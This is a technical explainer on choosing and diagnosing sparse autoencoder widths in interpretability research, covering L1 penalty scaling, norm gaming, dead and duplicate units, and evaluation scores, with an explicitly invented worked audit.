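The best-known evidence that L1 can find the right features comes from a 2022 Conjecture post by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They generated data in 256 dimensions from 512 random feature directions. On average, 5 features were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The decoder columns had length 1, so the autoencoder couldn't evade the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening the columns.

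To measure success, they found the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest decoder column, and used the average over all 512 features as the score. With 512 units, the score was high for L1 coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3. The autoencoders recovered almost all the features at widths from one to eight times the true number, though the score fell slowly as the width increased.

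This is good evidence that an overly wide autoencoder can still contain the true features. But it is weak evidence about their number, because the score ignores every column that isn't the best match for some feature. At eight times the true number, the autoencoder has 4,096 units, and at least 3,584 of them don't affect the score. They could be dead, or they could be live copies or composites. The post mentions that the score fails to account for redundant copies.

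The results on dead units were more encouraging. Conjecture counted a unit as dead if it hadn't activated in the last 500 batches (128,000 inputs). Dead units almost never appeared when the autoencoder had 512 units or fewer, and began to appear when the width or the L1 coefficient was too large. The largest combination of width and coefficient without dead units was exactly 512 units and 0.177, well inside the range that gave the best recovery.

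Conjecture's proposal to choose the width by when dead units first appear relies on the weaker claim that some spare units die in a dictionary that is too wide. The number of live units equals the number of features only if every spare unit dies and no unit needed to represent the data does.

The way Conjecture wrote the loss also complicates comparisons between widths. It divided the squared error by the number of input entries and the L1 sum by the number of units. If α is the post's coefficient, multiplying the whole loss by 256 gives the λ used here:

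λ = 256α/m.

At α = 0.177, λ is 0.089 for 512 units and 0.011 for 4,096, so a wider autoencoder had a weaker penalty at the same coefficient α. This probably explains much of the post's finding that larger dictionaries need larger coefficients.

Conjecture trained autoencoders on activations from a six-layer transformer language model with 31 million parameters and found no dead units, even at a width of 102,400. Taken at face value, this would mean more than 400 features for each of the 256 dimensions of the model's residual stream, the vector that carries information between its layers. Conjecture called this very weak evidence and said that noise in the data could also explain the lack of dead units.

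The averaged penalty is another reason for doubt. With the same coefficient and input size, λ is 200 times smaller at a width of 102,400 than at 512, so the penalty put little pressure on spare units to switch off. Autoencoders of different widths also learned quite different directions, and the average best match between them never exceeded about 0.4. If they had all found the same true features, their dictionaries should have matched closely.

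In a later comment on the post, Sharkey called the division by width "pretty silly" because the penalty shouldn't weaken as the dictionary grows. He strongly suspected that the language-model autoencoders hadn't trained for long enough, and he regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 features because many people had read too much into it.

He also wrote that the features sparse autoencoders learn are "probably too granular", which is close to saying that they learn too many. He explains this by saying that autoencoders find directions that are separable in the activations, which may not be the ones the network uses. He doesn't blame the L1 penalty for the granularity. His complaint about L1 is that it makes activations too small.

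### Units can die while features are still missing

A small number of live units isn't reliable either. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Each autoencoder took 128-dimensional inputs and had 1,024 units. About 75 percent of the units never activated on a sample of 50,000 inputs, even though the reconstruction was nearly perfect.

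He and colleagues suspect that their L1 coefficients were too small. But the usual argument is that the penalty removes spare units, so a small coefficient should have left too many alive, and the result was the reverse. Units can also die early in training because of large optimiser steps, as Norton found, in which case the number of live units depends on the initialisation and the learning rate as well as on the data.

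The numbers also resemble those of the plus-and-minus code described earlier, which uses two units for each input entry and activates one of each pair. For 128 inputs, that code has 256 live units, a quarter of 1,024. Its L0 is 128, and He and colleagues report that L0 sometimes approaches 128 in the later layers. With unit-length columns this code has a large L1 sum, but when λ is small that sum adds little to the loss.

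The resemblance may be a coincidence. Many of the live units had clear meanings, such as a move to a particular square, which wouldn't be expected of a pure plus-and-minus code. He and his colleagues attribute the high L0 mostly to the game, whose board positions involve many features at once.

A wide autoencoder can also lack units for features that the network uses. In the sentences about Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues studied an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) whose activations contain both names. Removing either name from these activations changed the model's output by a similar amount. At the best L1 coefficient they tried, the autoencoder with 8,192 units had matching units for 85 percent of the names in Mary's role but only 10 percent in John's role. The directions for Mary's role had slightly larger magnitudes. When the researchers reduced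 those magnitudes, the autoencoders had matching units for more names in John's role.

These errors can cancel. If the data has 100 true features, and the autoencoder misses 20 of them but has 20 extra units for composites, it still has 100 live units.

### Penalties that charge for live units

To make training reduce the live count, the loss has to depend on how each unit behaves over the whole dataset. One candidate is a group penalty, which treats all of a unit's activations as one group. For each unit, compute the root-mean-square of its normalised activation over all inputs, including those where it is zero:

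r_i = √(average of (f_i‖d_i‖)²).

The loss is then the squared error plus κ(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m), where κ sets the penalty's strength. Statisticians use the same idea in the group lasso, which can set a whole group of coefficients to zero at once. Rescaling unit i doesn't change r_i, so norm gaming doesn't lower this penalty.

If a unit is active on a fraction p of inputs with a normalised activation of 1, its r_i is √p. If two units are each active on a different half of those inputs, their r_i values add up to 2√(p/2), which is 41 percent more. The group penalty therefore discourages splitting a unit into two that are active on different inputs, while L1 does not.

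It also discourages many composites. In the three-unit example, suppose each feature occurs alone on a fraction s of inputs and together with the other on a fraction q. The sum of the r_i is 2√(s + q) for the two true units and 2√s + √(2q) for the three-unit code. The three-unit code has the smaller sum only if s is less than q/8, meaning that each feature occurs alone in less than a ninth of its appearances. Under L1, the three-unit code has the lower penalty if the two features ever occur together.

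But the group penalty doesn't increase when a unit is replaced by exact copies. If two units are active on the same inputs, each with half the original activation, each r_i is half as large and the sum stays the same. To discourage copies as well, the penalty has to be a concave function of r_i, such as its square root.

| Penalty | Two units active together | Two units taking turns |
|---|---|---|
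| Sum of r_i | No change | 41% more |
| Sum of √r_i | 41% more | 68% more |
| Number of live units | 100% more | 100% more |

Weight decay on the decoder has a similar effect, because its two-thirds-power penalty also rises in both cases.

All such penalties discourage the autoencoder from representing rare features. Representing a feature of strength 1 that occurs on a fraction p of inputs reduces the average squared error in proportion to p, but adds a group penalty proportional to √p. The unit therefore lowers the total loss only if p is greater than κ²/4. With κ = 0.01, the autoencoder drops any feature that occurs on fewer than one input in 40,000. A penalty on the square root of r_i is harsher still, because its slope is infinite at zero, which pushes barely active units very strongly towards dying.

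Computing the r_i separately for each batch would also undo much of the benefit. A unit that activates in only one batch in 100 has an r_i of zero in the other 99, so its average penalty is proportional to how often it activates, as with L1. Rare units could again split into several units that take turns activating, without increasing the total penalty. A running average over many batches would avoid this.

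These results follow from the formulas. Published tests of group penalties in sparse autoencoders for language models seem to be rare, so it is unclear how well these penalties work in practice.

### Is there a true number to find?

A penalty on live units can recover the true number of features only if such a number exists. It does in synthetic data, where the experimenter chooses it, but researchers disagree about whether it does for language models.

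*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests the idea that a large enough autoencoder would find a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. It compares eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two on a Gemma 2 model. The first test inserts units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, one at a time. In GPT-2, units whose columns had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every column in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve the reconstruction, because they added information the smaller autoencoder lacked. More similar units tended to make it worse, because they repeated information it already had.

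The second test is evidence that limited width is not the only obstacle to a complete list of features. It trains another sparse autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first, to see whether the columns are themselves sparse combinations of simpler directions. Often they are. A unit for Einstein breaks down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, and such directions resemble units in smaller autoencoders. A wider autoencoder can thus add both features that a narrower one missed and composites of features that the narrower one already had.

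L1 and other sparsity objectives reward composite features even in synthetic data where the true features are known, so the failure may lie in the method and doesn't prove that no true list exists. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* shows that some data does determine a minimal set of features. Makelov and colleagues caution, however, that a property that seems like a single feature to a person may not belong to the sparsest description of the model's activations. In that case, using ten units for a two-valued property would be a mistake only by the human standard.

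Shi and colleagues make the question more precise by counting the features that a decoder can read back from a layer, given the type of decoder, the distribution of feature values and the error allowed. Changing any of these can change the count, so a layer has no definite number of features until all three are specified. For example, a single linear map that reads back every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. Sparse optimisation needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor.

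Good evaluation scores don't show that an autoencoder has found the true number of features, since it can score well while splitting one feature into several units. Shi and colleagues also cite autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points but still scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* leaves open whether a canonical list of features exists and recommends trying several widths and choosing the one that best suits the task.

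## How can one tell what is wrong with a trained autoencoder?

The decoder norms are the first thing to check, because activation sizes mean little until the norms are known. The later checks for duplicates, composites and dead units all depend on those sizes.

### Is the penalty working?

One can check for norm gaming by recording the length of every unit's decoder column and encoder row (with its bias) during training, and plotting the smallest, median and largest values. Norm gaming lengthens the columns and shortens the rows by about the same factor. If both grow, the units are making larger contributions, which is normal early in training.

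It helps to plot the decoder norms of dead units separately. Their columns receive no gradient, so if most units are dead, the overall median norm can stay at its starting value while every live column grows. Long columns are harmless if the penalty is weighted by decoder norm, but if the columns are constrained to unit length, any norm other than 1 is a bug.

Next, compare two averages over the same inputs:

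- R, the raw L1 sum, f_1 + … + f_m
- N, the normalised L1 sum, f_1‖d_1‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖.

N/R is the average decoder norm, weighted by activation, and λR/N is the average effective penalty. If R is 0.5, N is 5 and λ is 0.1, the effective penalty is 0.01. Training logs often show only λR, which falls steadily under norm gaming and so looks like progress.

| Raw L1 | Normalised L1 | L0 | Likely meaning |
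|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady or rising | Norm gaming |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The code is getting sparser |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | The same number of units contribute less, so check whether the error is rising |

One can then halve every encoder row and encoder bias, double every decoder column, leave the decoder bias alone, and compute the actual training loss on a batch. (A JumpReLU autoencoder also needs its thresholds halved.) If the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty halves, the loss rewards norm gaming. This test shows only that training could evade the penalty this way. The decoder norms and the ratio N/R show how far it has done so.

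If the penalty stays the same, it includes the norm factor. Columns can still drift if the code treats ‖d_i‖ as a constant when it computes gradients. The penalty then shrinks the encoder but never the decoder, so the columns keep growing. The effective penalty stays at λ, because the longer column also increases the penalty's gradient on the activation. Computing the combination of gradients on the left side of the drift equation reveals this bug, since the result should be zero for a norm-weighted penalty.

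Finally, train several autoencoders with different values of λ. If L0 and the squared error barely move when λ rises tenfold, the penalty isn't binding. For comparison, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained L1 autoencoders with 128 units on the activations of a toy network that represents 22 features well:

| λ | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 |
| 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 |
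| 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 |

The penalty clearly affects the code here, but if L0 stayed flat as λ changed, that alone wouldn't prove the penalty had no effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on synthetic data with an average of 11 active features per input, and L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ. They regard this as a strength of the training method, Anthropic's tanh recipe.

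With an L1 penalty and fixed decoder norms, the squared error can show whether the penalty is having an effect. The penalty makes each active unit λ/2 too small, so k active units with orthogonal decoder columns add kλ²/4 to the error. For k = 5, that is 0.0125 at λ = 0.1 and 0.05 at λ = 0.2. If the error rises like this while L0 stays flat, the penalty is shrinking the activations without changing which units are active. If the error stays flat too, the penalty is having very little effect. This test doesn't work for the tanh penalty, which hardly shrinks strong activations.

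Some training code adjusts λ automatically to reach a chosen L0, as *SynthSAEBench* does for its L1 autoencoders. Norm gaming then can't be detected from L0, but a λ that keeps rising late in training would be a warning sign.

### Why the count depends on how you count

Many scripts count a unit as active only if its activation exceeds a fixed cutoff, such as 0.01. Suppose three units have normalised activations of 3, 0.8 and 0.05 on some input. If their columns have length 1, all three count as active. If the columns have length 100, the raw activations are 0.03, 0.008 and 0.0005, so only the first unit counts as active. The reconstruction is the same, but the measured L0 falls from 3 to 1. A unit whose raw activations never reach the cutoff would look dead. Cutoffs should therefore apply to normalised activations.

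One still has to choose a cutoff between active and inactive. Lu and colleagues plotted histograms of activation sizes for autoencoders trained on MNIST. With an L1 penalty, the sizes ranged from very small to large with no clear gap between active and inactive, whereas with a penalty on the logarithm of the activation, they fell into two separate groups. Norm gaming probably doesn't explain the lack of a gap under L1, because the training loss also penalised large decoder weights.

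To avoid picking a cutoff by eye, they chose the one that minimised the average variance within the two groups it created. On MNIST they applied this rule to the logarithms of the activations, because the activations varied widely in size. The rule always returns a cutoff, even when the histogram has no gap, so the resulting counts are comparable but not necessarily correct. A plot of L0 against the cutoff shows how much the choice matters.

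They then counted active units on two datasets. The synthetic data lay in three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space, and each autoencoder trained on it had 20 units. The other data came from a layer of a Pythia language model, and each autoencoder trained on that had 300 units. VAEase is their own variational design.

| Method | Units used in each of the three subspaces | Average active units per input, Pythia |
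|---|---|---|
| True dimension | 4, 4, 4 | Unknown |
| L1 | 10, 11, 8 | 38.2 |
| Log penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 58.2 |
| TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 30.0 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 22.5 |

The Pythia figures count the active units per input, so they correspond to L0. The synthetic figures are counts per subspace, based on each unit's average activation over the points in that subspace. TopK could score 10 even though k was 4 because different points in the same subspace used different units, though none used more than four. L1 used too many units even with the decoder weights under control, but neither column gives the number of units that were live over the whole dataset.

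The effect of sample size on the live count follows from a short formula. If a unit activates on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in T independent inputs is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

For a unit that activates once per million inputs:

| Inputs sampled | Chance of seeing the unit |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

If an autoencoder has 1,000 such units, about 632 will look live in a sample of a million tokens, and practically all will in a sample of ten million. Language data makes this worse, because tokens from the same document aren't independent. A unit for a rare topic may activate fifty times in one document and never in the next thousand.

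A unit that never activates in a sample may still activate rarely. If it never activates on T independent inputs, we can be 95 percent confident that its activation probability is below about 3/T. *SynthSAEBench* found that some of its "dead" units still activated occasionally. Counting the units that activate at least once in samples of several sizes shows whether the count has levelled off.

### Copies, composites, noise and dead units

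Once the decoder norms are correct, one can look for duplicates among the live units by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of their decoder columns. In 512 dimensions, random directions have similarities of about ±0.04, so a value above 0.9 isn't chance. The sign matters because columns that point in opposite directions aren't copies. Copies also activate on the same inputs, whereas units with similar columns that activate on different inputs more likely each represent part of a single feature.

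Composites are harder to find. In the three-unit code from the previous section, the composite's column has a similarity of 0.71 with the column of each of its parts, but the parts are inactive whenever the composite is active. A unit may be a composite if its column is close to the sum of two other units' columns but it is rarely active at the same time as them.

A deletion test can then distinguish copies from composites. One deletes a unit, takes the inputs on which it was active, and solves for the best nonnegative activations of the remaining units with their decoder columns fixed. Rerunning the encoder isn't enough, because the encoder would leave the composite's parts inactive.

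| Result of deleting a unit and solving again | Likely kind of unit |
|---|---|
| One other unit takes over, with the same error and L1 sum | Duplicate |
| Two or three units take over, with about the same error and a higher L1 sum | Composite |
| The error stays high | No substitute exists |

If a deleted duplicate is restored before the next unit is tested, both members of the pair will look unnecessary. The test misses composites whose parts have no units of their own, such as a "blue square" unit in a dictionary without units for "blue" or "square".

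Ablation, setting a unit's activation to zero, can also show whether the unit affects more than one feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* divides the fall in the intended feature's output by the average movement of all the other outputs. That average can hide a composite. Suppose ablating a unit lowers two of 32 outputs equally and leaves the rest unchanged. The average movement of the other 31 is 1/31 of the intended effect, so the ratio is 31 and the unit looks highly specific. Dividing by the largest unintended movement instead would give a ratio of 1, showing that the unit affects a second feature just as strongly.

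Noise can keep spare units alive too. With columns of length 1 and λ = 0.1, the cutoff for activating a unit is 0.05. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 exceeds that on about 0.6 percent of inputs, which is more than enough to make a unit live. If norm gaming has lengthened the column to 4, the cutoff falls to 0.0125 and noise exceeds it on about 27 percent of inputs. Units that represent noise tend to have small normalised activations just above zero, and their directions usually change from one random seed to another. In synthetic data, one can test for such a unit directly by checking whether deleting it brings the reconstruction closer to the noise-free input.

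A researcher can check when the dead units last activated. If most of them died in the first few hundred steps, the cause is more likely to be large optimiser steps or a poor initialisation than a shortage of features. A researcher can also reset some dead units to point in the direction of badly reconstructed inputs, as Bricken and colleagues did, and continue training. If those units stay active and the error falls noticeably, the autoencoder had lacked units for something in the data, though the revived units might be composites. If they die again, the autoencoder probably didn't need them.

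### Testing the setup where the answer is known

None of these checks can reveal how many features a language model has, but the whole training setup can be tested on synthetic data with a known number. The usual score is the mean max cosine similarity, which Conjecture used. For G true features with unit directions g_j, it is

(1/G) × the sum over j of the largest value of g_j · d_i / ‖d_i‖ over all units i.

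Besides ignoring surplus columns, this score rises with width by chance. For random features in 50 dimensions, 100 random columns score about 0.35 and 400 random columns about 0.41, so a score needs to be compared with that of an untrained dictionary of the same width. (*SynthSAEBench* uses a similar name, "mean max absolute cosine similarity", for the overlap of the true features with one another, which is a property of the data.)

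*SynthSAEBench* offers two other scores. Its matching score pairs columns and true features one to one and averages the similarity of the pairs. Its uniqueness score finds the best-matching feature for each unit and divides the number of different features found by the number of units. Here is how the scores would treat two dictionaries with 400 units, for data with 100 true features:

| Score | 100 correct units and 300 dead ones | Four live copies of each correct unit |
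|---|---|---|
| Mean max cosine similarity | 1 | 1 |
| One-to-one matching | 1 | 1 |
| Uniqueness, all units | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniqueness, live units only | 1 | 0.25 |
| Live count | 100 | 400 |

Only the last two rows distinguish them. One-to-one matching doesn't penalise the copies here, because it leaves the surplus units out of the average.

The standard benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the recommended autoencoders have 4,096 units. They are deliberately too narrow because autoencoders for language models probably are too. The benchmark's L1 autoencoders had no problem with dead units as long as λ increased gradually at the start, but they had fewer units than features, so this result doesn't show whether spare units die. A researcher can test that by reducing the benchmark to, say, 1,000 features and keeping the 4,096 units.

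The benchmark shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without learning the correct features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active units one after another, reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly. When each unit served as a detector for its closest feature, even the best design reached an average F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of only about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.97.

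A matching column also doesn't guarantee that the unit detects the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found matches with a similarity above 0.999 in which the unit never activated when the feature was present. The toy network stored two features in opposite directions, the autoencoder had one unit for that axis, and the similarity score ignored signs. A ReLU unit can activate for only one of the two directions, so the test should also record how often each unit activates when its feature is present.

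Even an autoencoder with the right number of units can learn the wrong features if L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, some of which tended to occur together and others apart. Most of their autoencoders used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch, so L0 is fixed on average but can vary between inputs. The autoencoder learned every feature when L0 was set to its true value of 11. At 18, many units were still correct but others mixed several features, and at 5, every unit mixed features.

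At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder, which had learned mixtures of features, had a squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder built from the true features had an error of 4.88. When only five units may activate and eleven features are present, a column gives a lower error if it includes a bit of the features that usually occur with its own. An L1 penalty that is too strong may have a similar effect, although these experiments didn't use L1. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still gave the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many units wrong.

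To find a suitable L0 without knowing the features, they propose a decoder-projection score. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch of b inputs and subtract the decoder bias from each.
2. Compute the dot product of every input with every decoder column, which gives b × m numbers.
3. Sort the numbers from largest to smallest and read off the one in position n × b, where n is well above any plausible L0.

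If each column represents one feature, most columns are nearly orthogonal to a typical input, and the score is low. Columns that mix features overlap with more inputs and raise the score. In the synthetic experiment, the score was lowest at the true L0. For autoencoders with 32,768 units on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance at predicting labels from a few units also peaked near that L0. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this measure.

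The score depends on column length, so an autoencoder with free norms needs folding first. The score also can't detect duplicates, because a copy of a correct column is just as orthogonal to most inputs as the original. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's alternative, the average absolute cosine similarity between columns, barely detects them either. With four copies of each of 100 orthogonal features, fewer than 1 percent of the column pairs are copies of each other, so the average is about 0.0075.

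### From symptoms to causes

| Cause | Symptoms | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm gaming | Decoder norms rise, raw L1 falls, normalised L1 and L0 don't | Rescaling by hand lowers the training penalty |
| λ too low | Norms are stable, L0 is high, error is low | L0 falls and error rises when λ increases |
| Duplicates | Pairs of nearly parallel columns | One unit replaces the other at the same L1 sum |
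| Composites | A column is close to the sum of others that are silent when it is active | Two or three units replace it at a higher L1 sum |
| Noise | Many weak activations, different directions for each seed | Deleting the unit improves the match to noise-free synthetic inputs |
| Dead units | No activations in a large sample | They stay silent in a sample ten times larger |

Several of these causes often occur together. Norm gaming should be fixed first, since it makes room for units that represent noise.

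### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher generates data from 100 orthogonal features in 200 dimensions. Each input contains five of them, with strengths between 0.5 and 1.5, plus a little noise. She trains an autoencoder with 400 units, λ = 0.1 and unconstrained decoder norms, then a second one with unit-length decoder columns.

| | Free norms, step 10,000 | Free norms, step 100,000 | Unit length, step 100,000 |
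|---|---|---|---|
| Median decoder norm (live units) | 1.2 | 6 | 1 |
| Raw L1 sum | 4.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Normalised L1 sum | 5.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| L0 | 12 | 21 | 6 |
| Squared error | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| Live count (1 million inputs) | 330 | 362 | 180 |

In the free-norm run, the raw L1 sum falls by almost 80 percent while the normalised sum rises slightly, and the effective penalty drops to 0.1 × 0.9/5.4, or about 0.017. Rescaling by hand with a factor of 0.5 cuts the penalty from 0.09 to 0.045 and leaves the error at 0.006. Doubling λ hardly changes L0 or the error. Together, these results show that the fault is norm gaming. Counting only raw activations above 0.2 would have given an L0 of about 1.5 and made the code seem sparser than the data.

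With unit-length columns, doubling λ raises the error from 0.021 to 0.059, so the penalty now works. But 180 units are live, and the count is still 180 on ten million inputs. Using the deletion test, she finds 30 surplus copies and 35 composites that other units can replace. Deleting another 15 units brings the reconstruction closer to the noise-free data, so she classes them as noise, which leaves 100 units.

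Only 95 of those 100 columns match a true feature. Each of the other five combines a common feature with a rarer one that has no unit of its own, even though 220 units are dead. The mean max cosine similarity is still 0.98, because the best match is about 0.99 for 95 of the features and 0.71 for the other five. She could not have compared the columns with the true features in a language model, so the 100 remaining units would have looked like 100 features.

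### What a paper should report

A paper that gives a live count or compares L1 autoencoders should include:

- the exact penalty, including any norm factor, whether it sums or averages over units, and how the inputs were scaled
- the constraint on the decoder columns, and the smallest, median and largest norms after training
- both the raw and the normalised L1 sums
- L0, with the cutoff for an active unit stated in normalised activation
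- the live count at two or more sample sizes, and whether training revived dead units
- results for several values of λ and several random seeds.

If the paper treats the number of live units as an estimate of the number of features, it should also report how many of those units are duplicates or replaceable composites. It should also include results from the same training setup on synthetic data with fewer features than units.

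Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing methods at the same average sparsity, on the same data, and with the reconstruction inserted back into the language model in the same way. Differences in sparsity can change the results greatly. In one synthetic experiment they cite, TopK recovered 98.4 percent of the 128 true features at k = 20 but only 23.4 percent at k = 50. They also want papers to report separately on reconstruction, recovery of known features and the effect on the model's behaviour.
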